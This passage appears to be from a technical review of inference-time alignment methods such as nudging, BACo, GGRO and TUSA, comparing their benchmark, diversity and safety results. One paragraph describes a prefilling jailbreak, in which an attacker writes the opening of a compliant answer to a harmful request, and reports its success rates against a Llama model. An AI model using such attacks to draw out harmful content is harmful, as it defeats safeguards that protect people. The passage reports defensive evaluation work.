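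The scores on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, are also inconsistent. Nudging from Llama to Gemma scores 0.10 in the paper's 100-sample table and 0.90 in its full-set table, and Qwen to Llama scores 0.03 and 0.52. These differences are too large to be sampling error, and the paper doesn't explain them, so its XSTest results are best set aside. BlendIn's own score for Qwen to Llama on the full GSM8K set also differs between tables, with 0.29 in one and 0.12 in another that uses the same default settings.

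### How a few words narrow the rest of an answer

In a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to nudge Llama-3-70B and measured how strongly the inserted words affect the rest of an answer. The experiment also appears in a journal paper, *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025).

The measure is the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model has to choose from. It starts from entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when only one is possible. If *H_t* is the entropy at position *t* of an *N*-token answer, averaged over possible answers, the branching factor is

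B = exp[ (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N) / N ].

A model that always had two equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Alignment training typically makes the branching factor two to five times smaller, and near the start of an answer it can reduce it from about 12 to 1.2.

In the nudging experiment, most of the inserted words came early. The base model's branching factor dropped quickly on just-eval-instruct, a set of open-ended requests, and more slowly on MMLU. Yang's explanation is that the base model has already learned narrow, predictable ways of continuing an assistant's answer, but rarely begins them unaided because almost any text could follow a question on its own. A word like "Sure" makes most other continuations unlikely, and the next few tokens make them even less likely.

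Some of this narrowing would have happened anyway. Yang and colleagues found that a model's choices tend to narrow as it generates more text, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the opening of the model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Alignment affected how low it fell and how fast. A stricter test of the explanation would also insert words from a small untuned model, to measure how much of the drop depends on the words coming from an assistant.

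The experiment supports the explanation of why nudging works. Yang reports the branching factor and the positions of the nudges but no benchmark scores for the nudged model, so the experiment doesn't measure how well nudging works.

### When the goal is variety

A narrower set of continuations is more useful for a math problem than for a request for story ideas. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a base model's variety without its poor quality. (Yang also wrote the dissertation.) When they sampled ten answers per prompt, the base Llama-3-8B gave about eight distinct ones and its aligned version fewer than three, but a reward model rated the aligned version's answers far higher.

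Their method, BACo, switches between a base model and its own aligned version during an answer. They compared its coverage with that of several other methods, including nudging. To measure coverage, they varied a setting of each method, such as the threshold or the sampling temperature, plotted diversity against quality, and took the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are averages over 22 combinations of diversity and quality measures.

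| Test | Aligned model | Nudging | BACo (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (short open-ended requests) | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.474 |
| WildChat (real chatbot conversations) | 0.165 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| Narrative-Discourse (story continuations) | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.271 |
| Average | 0.186 | 0.261 | 0.403 |

Nudging had a better average than the aligned model, but nearly all of its lead came from WildChat. It contributed only 9.6 percent of the best trade-offs across all methods, compared with 39.0 percent for the aligned model and 32.7 percent for BACo. BACo's advantage in coverage did not hold for every model; with OLMo-2 on NoveltyBench, nudging scored 0.281 and BACo 0.236. The base and aligned models in these pairs were the same size, so these comparisons do not test whether a small model can steer a large one.

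One version of BACo reverses nudging's rule by using the base model where that model's top-1 probability is below the threshold, and the aligned model elsewhere. Both rules assume that an uncertain base model has several plausible ways to continue. If the goal is a helpful, correct answer, some of those continuations are bad, and the aligned model's choice is safer. But if someone asks for a summer destination in the United States, the base model is uncertain just before the place name because many places would do. An aligned model tends to name the same one each time. Nudging would use the aligned model at that point, while the reversed rule would use the base model.

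The reversed rule needs safeguards against the base model's usual failures, so BACo takes the first token from the aligned model, as nudging usually does in practice, and ends an answer only when the aligned model's most likely next token is the end token. The best version also leaves punctuation and formatting to the aligned model.

The uncertainty rule's own contribution is less clear. On NoveltyBench, the reversed rule alone had a coverage of 0.415, while switching between the models at random reached 0.451. Wang and colleagues point out that random switching mostly varies the wording, and that it contributed none of the best trade-offs on one measure of variety in meaning. Still, its average coverage for meaning was also slightly higher than the reversed rule's, at 0.409 against 0.397. BACo scored higher than random switching only with the punctuation rule added, when its overall coverage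 was 0.474. Much of the benefit seems to come simply from mixing the two models. Nudging scored 0.176 on the same test, which suggests that the positions it chooses are poor ones for variety.

### Other triggers and other sources of words

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) replace the small aligned model with a reward model, which scores answers for quality. The reward model's gradient shows how the score would change if the text changed slightly. Their method, GGRO, uses this gradient to estimate which token would improve the score most at an uncertain position, and inserts that token. The main model then continues to the next uncertain position. GGRO repeats this process several times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest score.

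Lin and Zhang, of Purdue University, applied GGRO to instruction-tuned models instead of base models. In their hardest test, an attacker makes a harmful request and also writes the first words of a compliant answer. These attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 54.0 percent of the time without GGRO and 26.2 percent with it. Generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward reduced the rate to 34.3 percent.

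One experiment tested nudging's trigger in another method, GGRO, without running nudging itself. GGRO normally intervenes when entropy is high, and the experiment replaced this with nudging's rule of intervening when the top-1 probability is low. Distributions with the same top-1 probability can have very different entropies. A model that gives 0.5 to each of two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while one that gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to each of 50 others has an entropy of 2.65. With nudging's trigger, successful attacks rose from 26 to 32 percent, and accuracy fell from 95 to 91 percent on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0 to 52.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Entropy may therefore be the better signal, although a base model without instruction tuning could behave differently. Using entropy would also make nudging harder to use with hosted models, since calculating it requires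 the whole distribution.

GGRO worked best at about the same intervention rate as nudging. At the recommended threshold, inserted tokens made up 9.7 percent of the text, and 26 percent of attacks succeeded on a sample of 100 prompts. Lowering the rate to 6.3 percent raised attack success to 38 percent. Raising it to 16.2 percent reduced attack success only slightly, to 25 percent, and did no visible harm.

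Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, proposed another method, TUSA, which takes the supervisor's certainty into account. The supervisor has only 4 million parameters and doesn't generate text. It uses the base model's internal state to accept or reject a proposed token, and after a rejection the program tries the base model's next candidate. Zhu and colleagues found that its accept-or-reject probabilities were close to even at most positions, so an existing method that consulted it at every token often relied on little more than guesses.

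TUSA uses the supervisor only when the supervisor's confidence multiplied by the rarity of the proposed word is high compared with the recent average of that product. Confidence is measured as the distance of the supervisor's probabilities from an even split. Weighting by rarity favors words with specific content over words like "the" and "of". This skipped about half of the interventions. On general requests, TUSA had a net win rate of about 5 percentage points over the every-token method, as scored by a reward model. On three safety tests, it also beat intervening equally often at random positions by 6 to 12 points.

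This evidence about nudging is only indirect, because nudging's small model is hundreds of times larger and writes words of its own. Confidence alone improved on the every-token method by only 0 to 4.5 points, depending on the setting, compared with 4.5 to 11 points when combined with the preference for rare words. That preference suits a supervisor that looks for dangerous content, but it would work against nudging, whose most useful words ("Sure", "So", "let's") are common.

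Gan and colleagues tried a related filter on nudging itself. It accepted a nudging token only if the small model was more certain than the base model and the token was already among the base model's likely candidates. GSM8K scores fell from 0.58 to 0.45 for Llama to Llama and from 0.66 to 0.41 for Gemma to Gemma. The second condition may have caused the drop, because it tends to reject nudging tokens at alignment-related positions, where they are most needed. Because the two conditions were applied together, the result doesn't show whether checking the nudging model's confidence alone would help.
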